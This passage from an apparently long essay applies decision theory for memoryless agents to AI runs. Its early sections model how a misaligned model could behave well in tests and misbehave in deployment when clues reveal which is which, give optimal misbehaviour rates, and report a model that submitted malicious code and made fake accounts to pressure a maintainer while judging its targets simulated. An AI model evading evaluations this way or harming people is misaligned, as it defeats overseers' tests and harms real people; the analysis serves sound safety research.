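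s(4 − 3p) + (1 − s)(4p − 3p²),

and the best p is (4 − 7s)/(6(1 − s)), or 0 once s reaches 4/7. At s = 0.25 this gives 1/2, compared with 2/3 on the road without signs. The absence of a sign is itself evidence that he has already passed the first exit. At s = 0.5 the best p is 1/6, the same as for the driver with a coin on the seat, whose coin showed heads at the first intersection on half his trips.

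For a tester, the sign is a flaw that gives away some of the tests.

| Tests with a giveaway | Behaves well when there is none | Passes the test | Misbehaves in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 22% |
| 25% | 50% | 63% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% | 58% | 49% |
| 75% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| All | – | 100% | 100% |

Across the first three rows, the pass rate barely changes while misbehaviour in deployment more than doubles, so a tester who tracked only the pass rate would miss the increase.

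Suppose a fraction t of deployments carry a mark that no test has. The best probability of behaving well when there is no mark is 2/(3(1 − t)), which reaches 1 at t = 1/3. For t of 1/3 or more, the model passes every test and misbehaves in exactly the marked deployments. With three or more tests, this happens at any value of t. For example, if one deployment in ten is marked, the model misbehaves in one deployment in ten, however many more tests are added.

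Kovařík and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model where either kind of episode may contain a conclusive clue. More tests help in some settings and have no effect in others, depending on which kind of episode contains such a clue more often.

This suggests that whatever a model can see in deployment, it should also see in some of its tests. Chen and colleagues prove that a large enough number of tests exposes a misaligned model almost surely if every clue turns up in tests with at least some minimum probability and the model would rather not be deployed than behave well. This holds even when the clues are quite informative and when clues in successive tests are related. The model must misbehave with some regularity after at least one kind of clue, or deployment would be worthless to it, and that clue keeps turning up in tests. Kovařík and colleagues note that the tester can also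 restrict what a deployed model may receive until its inputs match those in the tests.

A clue can affect a system's behavior even if the system doesn't reason about its situation. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment on digital organisms in which Wilke and others wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the ones the researchers checked.

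### Do current models recognise tests?

In 2025 Kovařík and colleagues called models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness "not particularly impressive". Models have since become more aware of tests, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which cites Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

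A model's suspicion that it is being tested is weaker evidence than a roadside sign. Its strength depends on how much more often it arises in tests than in deployment. If a model suspected a test in 90 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of real tasks, the suspicion would give it no clue. If it suspected one in 90 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real tasks, the suspicion would barely shift the odds, though its absence would double the odds that the task was real. The figures from Anthropic's audit cover only tests.

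The direction of the effect matters too. In the audit, the model's awareness of a test affected some of its choices, but cheema fairly complains that Anthropic says little about which way the choices moved or by how much. If a model suspects a test but behaves no differently, its suspicion does not distort the results.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during a cybersecurity evaluation (AISI, 2026). It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replays of the situation, in which the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked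 directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This behaviour does not fit the strategic model very well. The misaligned driver behaves well when he suspects a test, whereas Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. Such misconduct is easier for testers to detect because it shows up in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that the scene is simulated. A model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated may do so again in deployment.

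### Runs that care only about their own reward

So far, every run has had the same goal, as in Isbell's organization. Suppose instead that in each run the model cares only about that run's reward. It can take a gain of 1, which reduces the next run's reward by 2. It cannot see what it did in the previous run.

| Who decides | What taking the gain is worth | Choice | Average reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|
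| A planner who adds up all the rewards | 1 − 2 = −1 | Refrain | 0 |
| A run that controls only itself and values all the rewards | 1 − 2 = −1 | Refrain | 0 |
| A run that controls only itself and values its own reward | 1 | Take | −1 |
| A run that values its own reward and takes its choice to be shared | 1 − 2 = −1 | Refrain | 0 |

The figures are for a long series, in which the first and last runs have little effect. In a series of N runs, always taking the gain earns 2 − N in total, which is a loss when N is 3 or more.

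The proof that the best plan is always action-optimal assumes that all runs share a single payoff, so it doesn't apply when runs have private goals. A selfish run that controls only its own action takes the gain, because its loss from the previous run is the same whatever it does. Its belief about its position is therefore irrelevant. Randomizing doesn't help either, because the payoffs are linear.

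The selfish run in the last row refrains for a different reason. Taking the gain would be evidence that the previous run took it too, which would leave the present run 2 worse off. This evidence is strong enough to justify refraining if taking the gain raises the probability that the previous run took it by more than 50 percentage points. The argument also requires that the run not know it is first, because a first run has no predecessor.

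*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this choice with learning algorithms, using the same ratio of gain to loss. Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. The learner can't see its previous action and is trained only on the present reward. Here the designers wanted it to defect, because they had content recommenders in mind. A recommender that sacrifices accuracy today for a better reward tomorrow might be changing its users to make them easier to predict.

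Under ordinary training, the learners defected and so passed this check. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate with their future selves. This is because population-based training compares how well whole learners do, and a learner that cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation.

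Q-learning, a simpler method, also sometimes failed. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five experiments. While it mostly defects, it mostly records the reward for defecting after defection, −1/2, and while it mostly cooperates, it mostly records the reward for cooperating after cooperation, 0. Its estimates therefore mix up what an action causes with what usually accompanies it. Krueger and colleagues informally compare this to an agent who thinks that, if it is cooperating now, it was probably cooperating before. This is the case in the last row of the table, and here it arises from a learning rule with no decision theory built in.

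Their remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's restraint went to another. This brought behaviour in the simple tests close to the ordinary level, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in their simulated news recommender.

Later work on tests centres on concern for other runs. The misaligned systems of Chen and colleagues and of Kovařík and colleagues care only about what happens in deployment, so a run that behaves well in a test does so for the sake of a later run. If the driver with one test lacks this concern, a run that controls only itself gets nothing from a test, whatever it does, and gets 4 instead of 1 by misbehaving if it has been deployed. It therefore always misbehaves, and the first test catches it. A run that also lacks this concern but takes its choice to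 be shared reasons that it is more likely to be a deployed run if it behaves well. It behaves well with probability 0.53 under the frequency belief or 2/3 under the halfer belief. Before predicting how a model will respond to tests, a tester therefore has reason to find out how far the model's goals extend beyond the present run and whether it treats its choice as shared.

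## Which rule an episodic AI should follow

A memoryless model needs a rule for choosing within an episode, whether its developer writes the rule into the prompt or the model has to find one itself. Each run could work out the best plan for the whole problem and carry out its part. Aumann and colleagues instead evaluate one run's act at a time, using the frequency belief. A third option is to combine EDT with the halfer belief. In the original absent-minded driver problem, if the driver can randomize, all three rules lead to a continue-probability of 2/3, so they can differ only in other cases. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the decision tree settles which rule is right.

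### Working out the plan again in every run

In 2009 Wei Dai asked why anyone needed action-optimality when the driver could remember the best plan, or recompute it at each intersection, and follow it. The best plan does not depend on the probability of being at the first intersection. It exists even for a driver without a coin, for whom no fixed action passes the one-visit test. A driver who follows it also cannot get stuck in a stable but poor policy. Dai guessed that the economists had been asking what is rational for humans and had not thought of an AI, which could change how it decides. That guess is a little unfair to Aumann and colleagues, who keep the planning stage and use their test to check that the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

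Dai's rule belongs to updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai models the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure at the first intersection and, if the result is "continue", calls it again at the second. The driver works out which procedure would give the program the highest average payoff and follows it. He is updateless because he does not first adjust his beliefs to the fact that he is now at an intersection, as he would under other theories.

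For this to work, the run needs a description of the whole problem, and its goal must be to get the best average result across it. Every run with the same input must also do the same calculation. That last assumption matters most, because the plan is best only if the other runs follow it too.

A more philosophical complaint is that the driver may well wonder where he is, and a theory that never uses the answer seems to leave something out. Some defenders reply that the question is badly posed. On a trip that passes both exits, "this is the first intersection" is true at one moment and false at another, so it does not describe the trip as a whole. A less drastic reply is that the best plan can supply a belief whenever someone asks for one. Suppose the driver has to state the probability x that he is at the first intersection, and pays a penalty equal to the square of his error. If he pays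 at every visit, his average penalty per trip is

(1 − x)² + px²,

which is lowest at x = 1/(1 + p), the frequency belief. If each trip counts once, with the penalty averaged over the visits in it, the figure is

(1 − p/2)(1 − x)² + (p/2)x²,

which is lowest at x = 1 − p/2, the halfer belief. At p = 2/3 he would state 3/5 under one arrangement and 2/3 under the other. He needs no view about which belief is correct, as long as he knows how the questioner will score his answers.

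### Judging a single run

A run of a memoryless model can affect only its own output, and Aumann and colleagues base their one-visit test on this fact. But bad policies can pass the test, and even at a good policy the run may be indifferent between its acts. Choosing among the policies that pass still requires comparing them as plans. The test is nonetheless useful to a developer. If a model reasons causally and cares about the shared payoff, it has no reason to depart from a planning-optimal instruction in its prompt, provided it expects the other runs to follow that instruction.

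An evidential halfer avoids the bad policies when all the runs receive the same prompt, but problems arise when their observations differ. Conitzer's example of white and black rooms shows that an evidential decision-maker who treats her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other can accept bets that guarantee a loss. The usual fix is to treat the choice as evidence only about runs with identical observations, but this also has a drawback.

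Suppose the scheduler labels the two server prompts, so that the one o'clock run sees "job A" and the two o'clock run sees "job B". The best plan is then for A to restart the server and for B to leave it alone, which is worth 6 every time. But the old policy of restarting with probability 2/5, applied under both labels, is still stable. If B restarts with probability 2/5, A's expected payoff is 3.6 whether it restarts the server or leaves it alone, so neither a causal run nor an evidential run that treats the labels as unlinked has a reason to change. An evidential run that links the labels would choose the best common probability, which is again 2/5.

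A planner avoids this by comparing complete policies that give an act for every label. Dai's first version of UDT chose only an output for the input it received and could miss such combinations. A later version chooses the whole policy at once. The runs still need a convention, such as alphabetical order, because "B restarts, A refrains" is equally good.

### What the decision tree leaves out

The disagreement is partly about facts that a decision tree does not record. In their reply to the critics, Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether the decision-maker can choose when to decide, whether he plans in advance or decides only when he acts, whether he can change his policy while carrying it out and then change it again, and whether he has a random device. They say the answers make no difference to rational behaviour when recall is perfect but are crucial in some problems with imperfect recall.

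Piccione and Rubinstein's example of a woman who forgets what she saw, which Battigalli also discusses, shows how much can depend on whether she keeps a decision after forgetting the reason for it. If she has only her original plan to rely on when she guesses whether chance picked left or right, she can average at most 4. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that she can do better if she can postpone the decision until she has seen the move. If she then forgets the move but keeps her decision, she continues whichever move she saw, guesses correctly for a payoff of 5 or 6, and averages 5.5. The same game tree describes both cases. A developer chooses which case applies to a model, for instance by clearing the context but carrying over one field that holds the next action.

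One objection to this view is that it gives a run no advice. Lipman, who rejects the idea of one true model of a forgetful agent, and Piccione and Rubinstein would answer that theory can only clarify the logic of each way of reasoning. That answer is reasonable for a hypothetical driver, but with software the developer can settle most of the open questions. The developer knows whether sampling is on, whether the runs share a seed, how many runs there are and whether one run can rewrite the instructions of the next.

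Binmore, in *A Note On Imperfect Recall*, suggests that the driver's paradox is less telling when the uncertainties are objective frequencies. That condition usually holds for deployed models, because an operator with a log can count fifteen visits in nine trips and calculate that 3/5 of the visits are to the first intersection. But the count determines only the belief, not the choice. A causal driver and an evidential driver can both accept 3/5, yet the causal driver will plan to continue with probability 2/3 and the evidential driver with probability 0.53.

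### A model that never made a plan

The driver makes a plan in the bar, but a model starts each episode with a prompt and has decided nothing beforehand. Training shaped its dispositions and a developer wrote its instructions, but the model chose neither. Halpern and Pass define good play for forgetful players by assuming that they choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them. That assumption fits a model only if somebody else's choice can count as the model's own.

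Some philosophers deny that a past plan binds even the person who made it. Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* that, for judging rationality, the relation between two stages of one person is not importantly different from the relation between stages of two people. Lenman, reviewing Hedden's book in *Reasons without Humans*, sets out the two claims behind this view: each requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position. On this view, the driver's decision in the bar binds him no more than a stranger's decision would.

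The claim is startling for people but fairly natural for copies of a model, which may run on different machines and share no memories. The plan still matters as a prediction of what the other runs will do, and a run can use it without any past commitment. A run can treat the others as colleagues with the same aim. If it has good reason to expect them to follow the best plan, it can't do better by deviating, because every planning-optimal policy is also action-optimal.

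A tie is harder for the time-slice view. At the 2/3 policy, the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so exiting violates no requirement of the moment, but he earns 0 if he always breaks the tie that way. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality should include at least one norm that spans time, a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The driver's tie seems to be another case that calls for a norm spanning time. A memoryless model could obey a norm of this kind only if each run filled the gaps in the same way. For example, a prompt that requires both reports to use the same format without naming one is a partial plan, and two runs that complete it separately may choose different formats.

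An AI can follow the updateless rule without remembering a plan, because each run recomputes the plan. The AI still needs a reason to care about the prior standpoint. DiGiovanni grants in *Against dynamic consistency* that it may be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, because holding that belief will be beneficial. But people also use such arguments where no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the present one, and the justification fails in those cases.

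The developer of a deployed model usually had a planning stage before the runs began and cares about the total result across them, which is a reason to give the model the best plan. The model has the same reason to follow that plan to the extent that it shares the developer's aim, so the argument does not apply to a run with private goals. The best plan is therefore well supported as a rule for designers, but less well supported as something reason requires of every run.

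### When the other runs behave differently

Recomputing the plan can go wrong if the other runs do not do the same. Suppose the driver learns that at any other visit he continues with probability 1/2, because an old habit takes over, and he is sure that only his present choice is open. He is then at the first intersection with probability 2/3. Continuing is worth

2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2,

and exiting is worth 1/3 × 4, or 4/3. He should continue for certain. If he tossed the 2/3 coin from his original plan, he would expect only 16/9, or about 1.78.

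The fault lies with a plan that ignored the errors. A planner who knows about them can allow for them. Let e be the chance, at each visit, that the driver acts on a fair coin toss instead of the plan, and let x be the continue-probability in the plan. He then continues with an overall probability of (1 − e)x + e/2. The best overall figure is still 2/3, so the best plan is

x = (4 − 3e)/(6(1 − e)),

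up to a maximum of 1.

| Chance that a visit goes by the fair coin | Best continue-probability in the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 0.83 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 |

His average payoff stays at 4/3 until e passes 2/3. As e rises further, his best plan is always to continue, which is also the best choice for a driver who controls only one visit. The two rules therefore agree when they use the same facts about the other runs.

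An AI does worse if it wrongly treats its current run as the exception. If the driver believes at every intersection that he is reliable on this visit but not on the other, he continues at both and gets 1. His reason for treating this visit as the exception has to be one he would not also have at the other intersection.

Different versions of a model can provide such a reason. Suppose that on a share w of nights the new version handles both server runs. On the other nights an old version, which never restarts the server, handles one of them. Nothing in the prompt shows which kind of night it is. If the new version restarts with probability r, its expected payoff is

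w(2 + 8r − 10r²) + (1 − w)(2 + 4r),

and the best r is (1 + w)/(5w), up to a maximum of 1. This is 2/5 when the new version always handles both runs and 3/5 when it does so on half the nights. When it does so on a quarter of the nights or fewer, it should always restart.

CDT with the frequency belief leads to the same r, because that belief gives extra weight to nights on which the new version runs twice. EDT with the halfer belief also leads to this r, provided that the run treats only runs of its own version as sharing its choice. A run that uses CDT with the halfer belief would restart with probability 4/5 at w = 1/2, for an average of 3.6 instead of 3.8.

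A run with no information about its partner has a safe default in the server case. If it restarts with probability 2/5, its expected payoff is 3.6 whatever the other run does. With reliable information that its partner will not restart, a run can get 6, so the default gives up a lot when the run could have had better information. A developer can easily state in the prompt which version handles the other job, or send the same prompt a few hundred times to see whether the runs behave alike.

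### Information that the best plan leaves unused

A policy can depend on anything a run sees, so a planner does not normally want a run to ignore evidence. The exception arises when somebody's treatment of the model in one situation depends on what the model would do in another. Suppose a client tosses a fair coin every night. After tails, it asks the model to pay 1. After heads, it pays the company 10 if it predicts that the model would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth

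1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 1 = 4.5

per night, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Decision theorists call a case like this counterfactual mugging.

Now a run reads in its prompt that the coin landed tails. An updateless run pays, because paying after tails is part of the best policy. A run that follows CDT refuses, because paying costs 1 and brings nothing after tails. If no run on a heads night sees the same prompt, a run that follows EDT also refuses, whichever belief it holds, because once it takes tails as given, its choice is no longer evidence of any gain.

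The rules lead to different choices only if the client predicts without running the model on the tails prompt, such as by studying its answers to other questions. If the client does predict by running the model on that prompt, then one run reads it every night, either to make the prediction or for real. Under either belief, a run that reads the prompt has a 1/2 chance of being the prediction, and paying is worth 4.5 to it, so it should pay under all the rules.

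The case against paying is that after tails, the run's loss is real and the gain is impossible. On DiGiovanni's distinction, one can approve of a paying model from the earlier standpoint without the payment being rational after tails. A defender of the plan can answer that a developer who had to choose one policy for all nights would choose to pay, and that a model that refuses costs the company 4.5 a night on average. Both points are right, because the defender's concerns which policy the developer should choose, while the case against paying concerns what the run's own act will bring about.

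An AI can also follow a paying policy without being gullible. Anyone can send a message that mentions a coin and a reward. If a fraction c of such requests are genuine and the rest come from people who always ask for money and never pay out, the policy is worth 4.5c − (1 − c) per request. Paying is then the best plan only if more than about 18 per cent of the requests are genuine.

The updateless rule also doesn't specify which prior standpoint to use, so somebody must choose one. DiGiovanni notes that nobody floated in a void before knowing whether they would exist. A planner who knew less than the developer, such as one who did not know how many copies would run, would choose worse policies for no benefit. The most defensible standpoint seems to be whatever the developer knows when deploying the model. Each run can safely add any information that all runs receive alike and that nobody's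 prediction depends on.

### A run inside a predictor's simulation

When the client predicts by running the model, a causal run can agree with the best plan if it may itself be the prediction. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this agreement extends. In Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000 and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to being a simulation that decides whether the predictor fills the closed box. Taking only the closed box then gains an expected $500,000 and loses an expected $500, for a net gain of $499,500. Any probability above about one in a thousand is enough to favor taking only the closed box.

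A less accurate predictor turns the problem into a version of Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. It could do this by tossing a coin, filling the box at random after heads, and simulating the agent after tails. Judged beforehand, taking only the closed box is worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent decides once after heads and twice after tails, so the probability that it is in the simulation is 1/3 under the frequency belief and 1/4 under the halfer belief. Either probability is high enough for a causal agent to take only the closed box.

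Cooper and colleagues then let other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways, each described by a function from the agent's probabilities to those of the other party. If the function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, the other party behaves as if it sampled some number of the agent's acts and responded to them. The agent can count those samples as runs of itself, so under the frequency belief with CDT, every best plan passes the one-run test. Tests before deployment fit this condition exactly, since the chance p^k of passing k tests is the chance that k sampled runs all pass.

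Their example concerns twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and can each cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each decision with probability

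1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision, took the majority answer, and acted on it five times in six. With two decisions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Her average payoff | Passes the one-run test |
|---|---|---|
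| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Self-locating beliefs can make the best plan acceptable to a causal agent, but the agent would also accept always defecting or the policy with the lowest payoff. These beliefs therefore need not lead the agent to the best plan.

Not every dependence is a polynomial. In a second version, Theodora's probability of cooperating at each decision is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which no fixed number of sampled acts can reproduce. Dorothea's best plan is to cooperate for certain, for 2.9. Cooper and colleagues offer two remedies. If the dependence is continuous, a series of models with more and more simulations comes as close to it as one likes, and in this example cooperating for certain is the only policy that passes once there are enough of them. If the dependence is also smooth enough to have a slope everywhere,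 the agent can match only the slope at the policy it expects to follow. It then weights each party by how often that party acts and by how strongly that party's behaviour responds to its own. On one such weighting Dorothea gives probability 5/6 to being Theodora at one of her two decisions, and cooperating gains her

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

These are strange beliefs, since Theodora may not be simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues defend them for exact predictions by suggesting that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. This defence is weaker for a twin who is merely similar. The weights are not unique, though every permitted choice accepts the same policies. The beliefs may have been chosen to produce an answer decided in advance, and a run that simply followed the best plan would get the same answer without them.

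The method fails when the dependence is discontinuous. Suppose a predictor fills the closed box exactly when the agent's probability of taking only that box is at least 0.9. The best plan is to take only that box with probability exactly 0.9, which has an expected value of $1,000,100. A causal agent is willing to randomize only if it finds the two acts equally good, so the probability it assigns to being in the predictor's reasoning must exactly offset the $1,000 in the open box. If that box held $2,000, the best plan would still be 0.9, but the same beliefs would no longer make the two acts equally good. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about location not depend on the payoffs, so the agent can't adjust its beliefs to the new amount.

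Their own result is more general. They prove that some decision problem has a single best plan that a causal agent would reject under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. A reasonable theory here must give some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, in which case the agent's act has its normal effect, and no probability to situations that cannot arise. A developer would create a jump of this kind by reading a model's probability of misbehaving from its internals and deploying it only if that probability was below 1 per cent.

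The method also requires each party to draw its acts independently at different moments. Two server runs that share a random seed violate this requirement. Their best plan is never to restart, which is worth 2, but a causal run that expects the other not to restart would rather restart and get 6.

### Where the rules agree and where they part

The table assumes that all the runs share one payoff. Each row adds a fact that the decision tree leaves out, and to that extent Piccione and Rubinstein are right that the tree does not determine the answer. Once a developer has fixed these facts, following the best plan is the only one of the three rules that never does worse than the other two by the developer's own standard. The case for the one-run test is strongest when a run has firm evidence that the other runs will not follow that plan.

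| Situation | Best plan for the whole problem | CDT with the frequency belief | EDT with the halfer belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, independent random draws, runs that reason alike | Best policy | Accepts it, may accept worse ones | Best policy |
| Same prompt, but only fixed actions | Best fixed action | May accept no policy | Best fixed action |
| Different prompts whose answers must fit together | Best combination | May keep a worse one | May keep a worse one |
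| Other runs known to follow another policy | Best response, if the plan allows for them | Best response | Best response, if the run counts only its own version |
| Predictor samples the model's acts on the same prompt | Best policy | Accepts it, may accept worse ones | Best policy |
| Predictor's response jumps at a threshold | Best policy | Sometimes rejects it | Best policy, if the choice is evidence of the prediction |
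| Run knows that the reward for paying can no longer arise, and no simulation sees its prompt | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
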